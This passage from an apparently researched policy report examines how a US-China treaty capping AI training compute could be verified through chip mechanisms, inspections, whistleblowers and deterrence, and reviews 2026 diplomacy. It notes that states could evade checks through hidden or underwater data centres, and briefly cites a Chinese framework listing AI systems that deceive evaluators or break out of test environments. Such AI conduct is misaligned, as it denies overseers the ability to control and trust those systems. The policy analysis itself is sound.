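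When a token does not match, the inspector measures how far it fell short. If the inspector's computer gives one token a total of 5.000 and the operator's token 4.999, the gap of 0.001 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 would suggest the operator had run something else. The test caps very large gaps so that one odd token does not dominate, then averages the gaps over many tokens. The inspector sets the threshold for suspicion by running the test on honest work, including work on every type of chip the agreement allows.

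Karvonen and colleagues used the test to detect operators who secretly compressed a model to 4-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run. With 300 tokens, the test ranked a compressed model as more suspicious than one run honestly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest operators' runs came from two types of chip. Allowing more kinds of hardware widens the range of results an honest operator could produce, so a dishonest operator can change more without being detected.

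The experiments covered inference only. Training is harder to reproduce because each step changes the weights that the next step uses, so small differences can accumulate. Restarting each segment from saved weights limits this accumulation. An inspector enforcing a FLOP limit also has an easier task than one looking for compression, because a banned training run would usually look nothing like the customer queries the operator had declared in its place. Harack and colleagues still call for urgent work on whether developers can make training on leading chips highly reproducible without losing much efficiency.

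Another approach is to remove the differences. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results when the chips, software and grouping of requests are the same. The trusted data centre could therefore use the same chips as the operator, if the operator recorded all these details. Neither side would have to trust those chips, as long as taps controlled what went in and out of them.

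Imperfect matching also affects the sampling formula. If a check exposes a false segment only 80 per cent of the time, 60 checks at q = 5 per cent have about a 91 per cent chance of finding a violation, instead of 95. False alarms are a bigger problem. If an honest segment fails one time in 100, an honest operator has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure in 60 checks. The failure rate would have to be closer to one in 10,000, or the parties would need an agreed way to recheck a failed segment before treating it as a violation.

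### What on-chip mechanisms could prove

On-chip mechanisms could replace parts of this scheme or strengthen it. Each supports a narrower claim than "nobody broke the limit".

**Attestation.** Each H100 has a secret key fused into it at the factory. The chip can use the key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and an inspector anywhere can check the signature. With confidential computing, the statement can also include hashes of the inputs and outputs, so the chips could produce the commitments without network taps. Harack and colleagues describe this as an alternative to taps and suggest that the parties could use both.

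Attestation doesn't cover chips that are not taking part, and anyone who extracts the key can forge the statements. Sources also disagree on whether attestation works at the scale of a training run. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several of them, citing an earlier design report. Harack and colleagues had noted in 2025 that Nvidia advertised its Blackwell chips as able to do this in large clusters with little loss of speed. Nvidia's advertising is weaker evidence than a test, but Ansari's source may be out of date.

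Yonadav Shavit proposed **logging snapshots of model weights** in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). As Ansari describes it, a chip's firmware would save a copy of the model's weights from time to time, compute a hash of the copy, and store the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. Inspectors would read the logs from a sample of chips and ask the operator for a training transcript that explains them. They would then rerun parts of the transcript to check whether the declared training could have produced those weights.

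The sampling formula applies to chips as well as segments. A month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s. For an operator with 100,000, that is 1 per cent of its chips, so inspectors would have to read the logs of about 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one used in the run. Snapshots can link a chip to a training run, but they do not by themselves show how many operations the run took, and are useless for chips that inspectors never see. Shavit left efficient and provably secure checking protocols to future work.

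**Location checks.** A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go both ways. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's key and is answering from nearer the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip has not left a region, but not which building it is in or what it is computing.

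**Offline licensing.** In 2024 James Petrie, who also worked on FlexHEG, proposed firmware that would require a chip to hold a signed licence. The chip would not need an internet connection, so the method could also work in isolated facilities. Ansari describes a version in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. If each licence covered a fixed number of operations, the number of licences issued would cap the chips' total FLOP. For example, licences of 10¹⁹ FLOP for each of 10,000 chips would allow 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. Each H100 would use up its allowance in about seven hours.

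This is a strong guarantee for chips that are meant to do little, but a weak one for a busy data centre. An operator who needs 10²⁵ FLOP a month to serve customers must have licences for that amount, and could use them for ten training runs at the limit instead. Licences would distinguish permitted from prohibited work only if they were tied to a training plan that the trusted data centre had approved.

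**Limits on links between chips.** Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange data quickly, while many finished models can run within one pod of chips. A "fixed set" design would let each chip communicate quickly only with approved partners in its own pod. One proposal would limit other connections to less than one gigabyte a second. This is one of the least intrusive options because inspectors would learn almost nothing about the operator's work. Harack and colleagues cite an analysis by Scher suggesting that such arrangements could make prohibited training about a hundred times as costly.

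Limits on bandwidth between chips would not make large-scale training impossible, and the obstacle they pose is shrinking. Ansari cites research where large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. The limits might still help for a few years, but a treaty that relied on them alone would be vulnerable to better algorithms.

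The flexible secure enclosure (FlexHEG) can support the widest range of claims. Its second processor monitors all the AI chip's instructions and data, so it can count each operation exactly once, record hashes of the training data and sign statements about the work. It can also support negative claims, such as that the chip took part in no other training run, by accounting for everything the chip did. The AI chip itself does not have to be trustworthy, because the second processor monitors everything that enters or leaves it. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the second processor's secret keys.

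FlexHEG could therefore do locally much of the checking that Harack and colleagues assign to a separate data centre. But nearly all the trust would then rest on one device, and someone who secretly defeated it could falsify every claim. Sending all of a chip's traffic through another processor may also slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. The designers say that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

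### Readiness in 2026

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build "speculative" ones. The ratings come from published literature, not hardware tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

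Many mechanisms have two ratings. For example, the attestation built into commercial chips is close to usable, but a version that could withstand a government with physical possession of the chip still needs research. Ansari has no separate entry for network taps or for a trusted data centre, the two main parts of the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose, so the entries for those parts below rest on the other evidence above.

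| Mechanism | Treaty claim it would support | Readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | The equipment matches the declaration | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | The total amount of computing is roughly as declared | Currently deployable for rough estimates |
| Network taps | The record of traffic is complete and unaltered | Not rated; design published, no hardware demonstration by June 2026 |
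| Trusted data centre | Sampled work matches the declaration | Not rated; security problems unsolved |
| Attestation | A chip ran the declared software | Near-term with commercial features; requires R&D to resist states |
| Logged weight snapshots | A declared training run produced these weights | Requires R&D |
| Location checks | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
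| Offline licensing | Chips cannot exceed their allowance | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links | Chips cannot easily combine for a large training run | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
| FlexHEG | A chip did the declared work and nothing else | Requires R&D |

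## The argument for starting with inspectors and equipment that exists

On-site inspection and rough power monitoring are the only methods in the readiness table that a treaty body could use today. Some researchers conclude that governments should start with these rather than wait for better devices. Inspectors would watch the chips, and owners would have to switch off any whose use the inspectors could not establish. Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed treaty of this kind, the MIRI draft. They do not object to new hardware, but they expect owners to be able to bypass any remote monitoring of current chips, so for now inspectors need physical access.

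Besides its limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs, the draft bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. It restricts further training because nobody can take back the copies of models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

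### Bringing the chips together

Inspectors cannot watch chips that are scattered across thousands of offices and universities. Each government would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move its chips into facilities declared to the treaty body. It would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty body had certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide working chips by reporting them broken.

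Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The draft also has rules against splitting a cluster to stay under the limit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same task over a network. Owners may not rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

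A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could train a model faster by using lower-precision arithmetic. The earlier estimate of 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴ assumed 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of maximum speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of maximum speed, and get 7.3 days and two years. Two years is still a long time to hide a training run, but the margin is smaller than under the earlier estimate, and Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

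The 120 days are a weakness because 10,000 H100s could complete about 40 banned runs in that time. Scher and colleagues describe an alternative in which governments declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that this might give states more opportunities to hide the smaller sites.

### Watching the chips or switching them off

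Inspectors would be at the declared sites continuously. The draft lets the treaty body combine their work with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations by the operator, and reruns of declared work. It also lists on-chip mechanisms, including ones that engineers could fit to existing chips. *Article VII*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same list. The main difference is that the longer draft adds remote deactivation, which would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips whose use nobody could verify.

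Both versions contain a rule that lets the treaty start without new devices. If the treaty body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, the owner must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must keep confirming that they are off. The treaty body does not have to prove a violation first.

Developers could still train models between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, under close supervision. They would have to show the treaty body all their training code and data before starting, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they would still see how the developer trains its models.

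Permanent inspection has precedents. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. In the American examples, though, a government inspects its own companies, whereas under the draft, officials of a rival state would work inside data centres that hold some of a country's most valuable secrets.

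### What inspections can and cannot find

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten verification methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Class | Cooperation needed from | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National technical means | Nobody | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent | The state under suspicion | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
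| Hardware-dependent | Chip makers | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden use |

A treaty that starts with inspectors would use the first two classes immediately and leave the third for later. This approach works well for finding unauthorised data centres but less well for finding unauthorised training. Wasil and colleagues think data-centre inspections could probably detect a banned training run only if the chips logged their own activity. Inspectors could partly make up for missing logs by interviewing the developer's staff, auditing its documents and training transcripts, and perhaps reviewing its code.

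A state could also try to evade the verification methods that don't need its permission. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could put a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. It could buy equipment through shell companies, or use older or domestically made chips that do not appear in customs data.

Evasion usually requires more people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have built underwater data centres, so the state might have to hire one of them, and an employee could report the project.

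### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programmes in which employees can confidentially read some of what their employer has declared. Someone who worked on an undeclared training run would then notice that it was missing. Employees would also regularly meet verifiers in person, which would make it harder for an employer or government to cut off contact.

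The draft by Scher and colleagues bans retaliation against whistleblowers, makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against them, and has the parties offer asylum to them and their families. It does not offer money, because a state might see payment as bribing its citizens to defect. Rewards are normal in some domestic programmes, and Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

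Interviews could expose people who don't intend to report anything, because a group has to keep its false story consistent. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would question people who have worked on restricted research or work in related fields. The interviewees' home state could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, though its presence might stop people from speaking freely. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect other secrets. They note that reliable lie detection would make interviews more useful, but don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

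These methods depend on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers had named for three large models:

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define these categories differently, and the counts leave out many others who might notice something, such as data centre maintenance staff. A secret project might also need far fewer people, especially if it repeated known methods. Baker and colleagues accept that a state could restrict a violation to a small group it had vetted and kept under surveillance. They expect automation to reduce the number of people who develop AI, although people might still run the organisations and build the data centres.

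A tip has to lead to evidence. The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto might arouse suspicion, since verifiers could presume, as Baker and colleagues point out, that an uncooperative party is violating the agreement. Even so, a treaty that depended on inspectors would need a stronger right to inspect.

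### How much protection six layers give

Baker and colleagues combine technical methods and human sources into six "layers" of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence activities

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, which requires checking the work on declared chips and finding any large hidden clusters. The last three layers could start with relatively little preparation. The on-chip and off-chip layers can probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

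Several weak layers can be strong together. If each layer misses a violation half the time, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that n layers all miss it is

(1/2)ⁿ

The chance that all six layers miss a violation is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. The three layers that rely on people would together miss 12.5 per cent of violations and detect 87.5 per cent, which is more than the 75 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

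But whistleblowers, interviews and spies can fail for the same reason, for instance if only a few loyal people know about the project. Suppose that a fraction c of violations are hidden in a way that defeats every layer, and that each layer independently misses a fraction m of the rest. All n layers then miss a violation with probability

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

If c is 20 per cent and each layer still misses half of all violations, m has to be 37.5 per cent.

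| Number of layers | Missed by all, unrelated failures | Missed by all, with a shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 20% |

With these illustrative numbers, even a hundred more layers that share the same weakness could not reduce the combined miss rate below 20 per cent. Only a layer without that weakness would help much. A device that measures what chips do could be such a layer, because it does not depend on anyone talking. Human sources can in turn protect the devices. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about any change to an existing chip's design, so a state that sabotaged a design would risk a leak.

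Layers also have to cover the route that the violator chooses. If six layers that fail independently cover declared data centres but only two of them can detect a hidden one, a violator will build a hidden one and escape detection 25 per cent of the time. Inspectors at declared sites do little to find hidden data centres, so the draft also relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

Several of the tools that the draft would use first are not among the six layers. Baker and colleagues treat security cameras, inspections for hidden clusters and rough classification of workloads from power readings as supplements, because these tools cannot complete any verification task on their own or can clearly be evaded. For declared chips, the rule about switching them off makes up for much of this weakness, since chips that are off cannot train anything.

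The six layers are also designed for activities larger than the smallest ones the draft would ban. Baker and colleagues consider work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, which is four times the draft's limit for new training. They conclude that six layers could eventually work, but this does not show that the layers could detect a run just over that limit, let alone a smaller one just over the approval threshold.

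### The cost of switching chips off

An inspector can confirm a shutdown without learning any secrets, but the owner loses the use of expensive equipment. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If the chips last four years, each idle year wastes about $78 million of that, not counting the value of the services they could have provided.

Waiting for better devices could use up most of a chip's useful life. Scher and colleagues estimate that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they say an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. A general shutdown rule would also be harder to negotiate because the country with more chips would lose more.

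The draft therefore allows chips to stay on when inspectors can verify their use. Existing equipment is enough for some permissions but not for others:

| What the treaty permits | What verifiers must establish | Is existing equipment enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No use of the chips | The power is off | Yes |
| Running existing models, but no training | Links between chips are too slow for large-scale training | Mostly, as long as training needs fast links |
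| Approved training below the limit | The run is the one that inspectors approved | Only if inspectors can examine the code and data closely |
| Some uses of existing models but not others | What the models are being used for | Unclear |

Inspectors could do much without new devices. For example, an operator could install slow cables and an inspector could check them, though new training methods are making this method less reliable. For approved training, inspectors would need enough access to know that the developer was following its plan, and states have often refused that sort of access. Network taps and reruns in a trusted data centre could provide the same assurance while revealing less.

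Distinguishing between uses of finished models would be harder still. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious to them that using existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. If models became capable enough to do so, verifiers would have to distinguish AI research from harmless work on the same chips. Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult this would be, and they think it could become impossible if governments wait too long.

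### What remains of the case for hardware

The draft is a good answer to the claim that a treaty limiting AI training is technically impossible without new hardware. Governments could start with inspectors and keep any chips they can't verify switched off. But they would have to accept a rival's inspectors and lose much of their computing power, and a government unwilling to do either might still insist on better devices before signing.

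Even a treaty of this kind would include verification hardware in the broad sense from the start, because it would use cameras, power meters and network measurements. But it could postpone new hardware, especially on-chip mechanisms.

Some new hardware might be hard to postpone for long. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may own clusters well above the 16-chip limit, and they are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues would let these clusters have less physical inspection and more automated verification. Without devices that both sides trusted, the owners would have to accept closer inspection or switch off their chips. Otherwise, the other side would have to accept weaker verification of the clusters it probably worried about most.

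## The argument that AI agreements will do without hardware verification

Governments have accepted weak verification before, and sometimes none. Sceptics of verification hardware expect them to do so again with AI. They can point to a major arms-control treaty that has no inspectors, a theory in which the threat of sabotage takes the place of verification, and the 2026 talks between the United States and China, which produced several agreements but no published way of checking them.

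### The Biological Weapons Convention

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. More than 180 states have joined. The convention has no inspectors and no organisation to check compliance. Members are meant to exchange annual reports on some of their laboratories, but many do not file them, and nobody verifies the reports that are filed. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

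The United States could accept this because it thought it was giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because biological weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear ones. In the inequality p ≥ G / (G + L), G, the gain from cheating, was small. Even a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will detect a violation is enough to deter a party that would lose at least nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by getting away with it, and that condition is easy to meet when there is almost nothing to gain.

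The Soviet Union judged the gain differently and expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the convention. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people (Meselson et al., 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*), and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet Western governments learned its full scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. This is a discouraging precedent for treaties that would depend on whistleblowers.

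The lack of verification also meant that parties that complied could not prove it. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own until he visited their sites in December 1991.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the measures would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no verification regime.

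Sceptics conclude from this that states can prefer an unverified ban to inspections that expose their secrets, and can live with one for half a century. But the United States objected that inspections would reveal too much and detect too little, and verification hardware is meant to correct both faults. Large AI projects should also be easier to find than biological weapons. A laboratory can grow a pathogen from a small sample with ordinary equipment, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips. Not everyone in Washington accepts the convention's lack of verification, either. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance.

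An AI treaty could follow the convention's pattern if leaders came to believe that a superintelligence would be useless to the state that built it, or would destroy that state along with everyone else. Neither side would then gain by cheating, and a promise might be enough. Similarly, cooperation in Aarne and Petrie's model becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. However, each side would have to hold this belief and be confident that the other did too. States would also still want the most capable AI they thought was safe. If they disagreed about where the danger began, the state that set the threshold higher would have a reason to exceed the agreed limit.

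### Deterrence in place of verification

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a way to restrain AI development without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI, or let it lose control of a system that endangered everyone. A state that feared either outcome could sabotage the rival's project.

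Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened state could begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs, then move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to physical attacks on the building. Because each side would know the other could do this, neither would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states agree on what would provoke each kind of attack and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

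Deterrence can make up for weak monitoring because it raises L, the loss from being caught. In the earlier illustration, with G at 3 and L at 1, outside intelligence had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, which was too low to deter cheating. If the threat of sabotage raised L to 4.5, the same chance would be enough.

The calculation changes if a state might attack by mistake. Let f be the chance that a state which has complied is punished anyway. Complying then has an expected payoff of −fL instead of zero, so a party complies only if

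(p − f)L ≥ (1 − p)G

With p at 40 per cent and G at 3, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the L needed to deter cheating from 4.5 to 6, and a rate of 30 per cent raises it to 18. If the false-alarm rate is also 40 per cent, no punishment is severe enough, because a state is as likely to be punished when it complies as when it cheats. Deterrence therefore depends on being able to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one.

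That is the hardest thing to establish about a data centre from outside. Spies inside an AI company might find out, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to provide much of the information. But a state that relied on spies would not know what it had missed, and it might have only days to decide whether a suspicious run justified an attack on a nuclear power.

The strategy itself includes a form of verification, which weakens it as an argument against verification. To reduce false alarms, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest AI inspectors that both sides would test in advance, and that would examine a facility's work and report only whether it complied. Verification hardware is meant to provide the same kind of narrow answer. A state would also still need some assurance that the inspection software was running on all the relevant chips and that nobody had altered it. Hendrycks, Schmidt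 and Wang separately propose firmware that checks a chip's location, to help keep chips away from terrorists and hostile states.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' lead trade negotiators, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, were in charge. They held a first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which cites a statement by China's commerce ministry.

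Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on the afternoon it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described a summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes, two of them on AI, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Under both, the governments would hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (next in November) and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI.

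Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. In mid-November the notification system was still not working, and officials were relying on direct contact between senior people, according to Reuters reporting summarised by the US broadcaster VOA (2026).

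Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists possible subjects that Bessent named for later sessions, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Before the leaders met again in November, he said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems. This was the part of the agenda closest to verification, although sharing a test does not let either side check what the other is training.

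US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the proposed AI discussions did not include export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. The dispute over chips then got worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A day earlier, the United States had announced a declaration with nine partner countries that included a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

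Any treaty that put devices on chips would have to deal with these disputes. A government trying to deny its rival advanced chips may not want to discuss which monitored chips the rival could keep. But a bargain could also combine export controls and verification by offering access to chips in return for monitoring. Neither government has proposed this publicly.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the meeting included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, as the Czech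 site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

At the end of November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also had not decided which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

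| Agreement in 2026 | What the two governments agreed | Limits AI development? | How the other side could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | To hold talks on AI | No | By attending |
| Washington, September | To exchange views and set up an incident channel | No | It could not know whether it had heard of every incident |
| Shenzhen, November | To keep humans involved in major military decisions | No, it concerns military use | No method explained |

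Hardware for counting FLOP would do little to verify the Shenzhen understanding. Unlike a large training run, an officer's approval of an attack might take only a moment, and it would look the same whether the officer had considered the decision or just pressed a button. To check it, a rival would need access to military command systems, which no government is likely to allow. The lack of monitoring in the understanding is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about how governments would treat a limit on training.

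### The governments' positions on slowing AI

The US administration has refused to slow AI development. A few weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the country could stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He then said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but that people had to watch the technology and be careful with it. Some members of Congress disagree. That month, one House Democrat called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

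China's position is less clear. Xi said in September, and again in November, that AI development should always be under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches, and their tone did differ. But Xi did not propose a limit on training in these remarks, and human control is compatible with training ever larger models. His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

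On 14 September Reuters asked the ministry about calls to slow frontier AI, including one from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. A spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as a response to how Amodei framed the issue, since the ministry took no position on any particular way to slow down. Amodei had paired his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on the competition as well as on safety.

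Chinese regulators recognise some of the dangers that worry supporters of a treaty. A framework from the country's cybersecurity standards committee lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance, and it gives independent evaluators no right to observe training. Zhao thinks the new dialogue could help with incidents, uncontrollable agents and criminal misuse, but he expects wider cooperation to be difficult because safety is closely tied to competition over chips and computing power.

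### Whether a treaty is likely and what it would contain

The record of 2026 is good evidence that the United States and China are unlikely to sign a treaty limiting AI development soon, since one government rejects such limits and the other has not asked for them. The same record is much weaker evidence that a treaty, if they did sign one, would lack hardware verification. The two claims are easy to confuse because either would lead us to expect no agreement with verification hardware in the next few years.

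The difference is clearer as a product of two probabilities:

P(treaty with hardware) = P(treaty) × P(hardware, given a treaty)

Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a treaty within some period at 5 per cent. One thinks that 80 per cent of possible treaties would include verification hardware, and the other thinks 20 per cent would. The first therefore gives a treaty with hardware a 4 per cent chance, and the second gives it a 1 per cent chance. Both would have expected a year like 2026, with talks, an incident channel and no limits on training, so its events do little to settle their disagreement.

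Deterrence could also make a treaty less likely. If the threat of sabotage restrained both sides well enough, they might never need one, but this would not show that a treaty would leave out hardware verification.

The record offers sceptics some support on the second probability. Both leaders are willing to announce commitments before anyone has worked out how to monitor them, and Washington prefers to keep chips out of AI talks. If these habits lasted, the two governments might sign an equally general limit on AI development, such as a promise never to let AI systems improve themselves without human control. Without a threshold or an agreed definition of control, inspectors would have nothing definite to measure. Such an agreement would count in the sceptics' favour, although it might not limit much.

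The agreements of 2026 require little of either side, and neither would gain much by breaking them. But if an agreement stopped companies from training the models they wanted, a violator could gain a lead that its rival had given up. Governments would also have to change their minds before signing such an agreement, and whatever changed them would probably affect their views on verification. A government frightened enough of AI to restrict its own companies would have good reason to fear a rival that ignored the limit.

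An agreement might also be made in a hurry. If a serious accident persuaded both governments to stop large training runs within weeks, they could not wait years for new devices. They would have to start with the inspectors, intelligence services and equipment they already had, and decide whether to promise better tools later.

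## What earlier treaties did when verification tools were missing

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on nuclear tests before they had agreed how to measure each other's compliance. For more than 14 years, both promised to respect the limit while they argued about how to check it. This is one of four cases from nuclear arms control that bear on the second part of the claim, that a treaty would commit its parties to develop missing verification hardware together. In all four, governments did technical work on verification together, but only one case produced a treaty clause about examining new tools, and that clause requires little of the parties.

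### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiators wrote it in five weeks so that the two leaders would have something to sign at their summit. Timerbaev, who was deputy head of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both governments also wanted an agreement to strengthen détente.

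The difficulty was measuring yield. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded up to thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists use a relation of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

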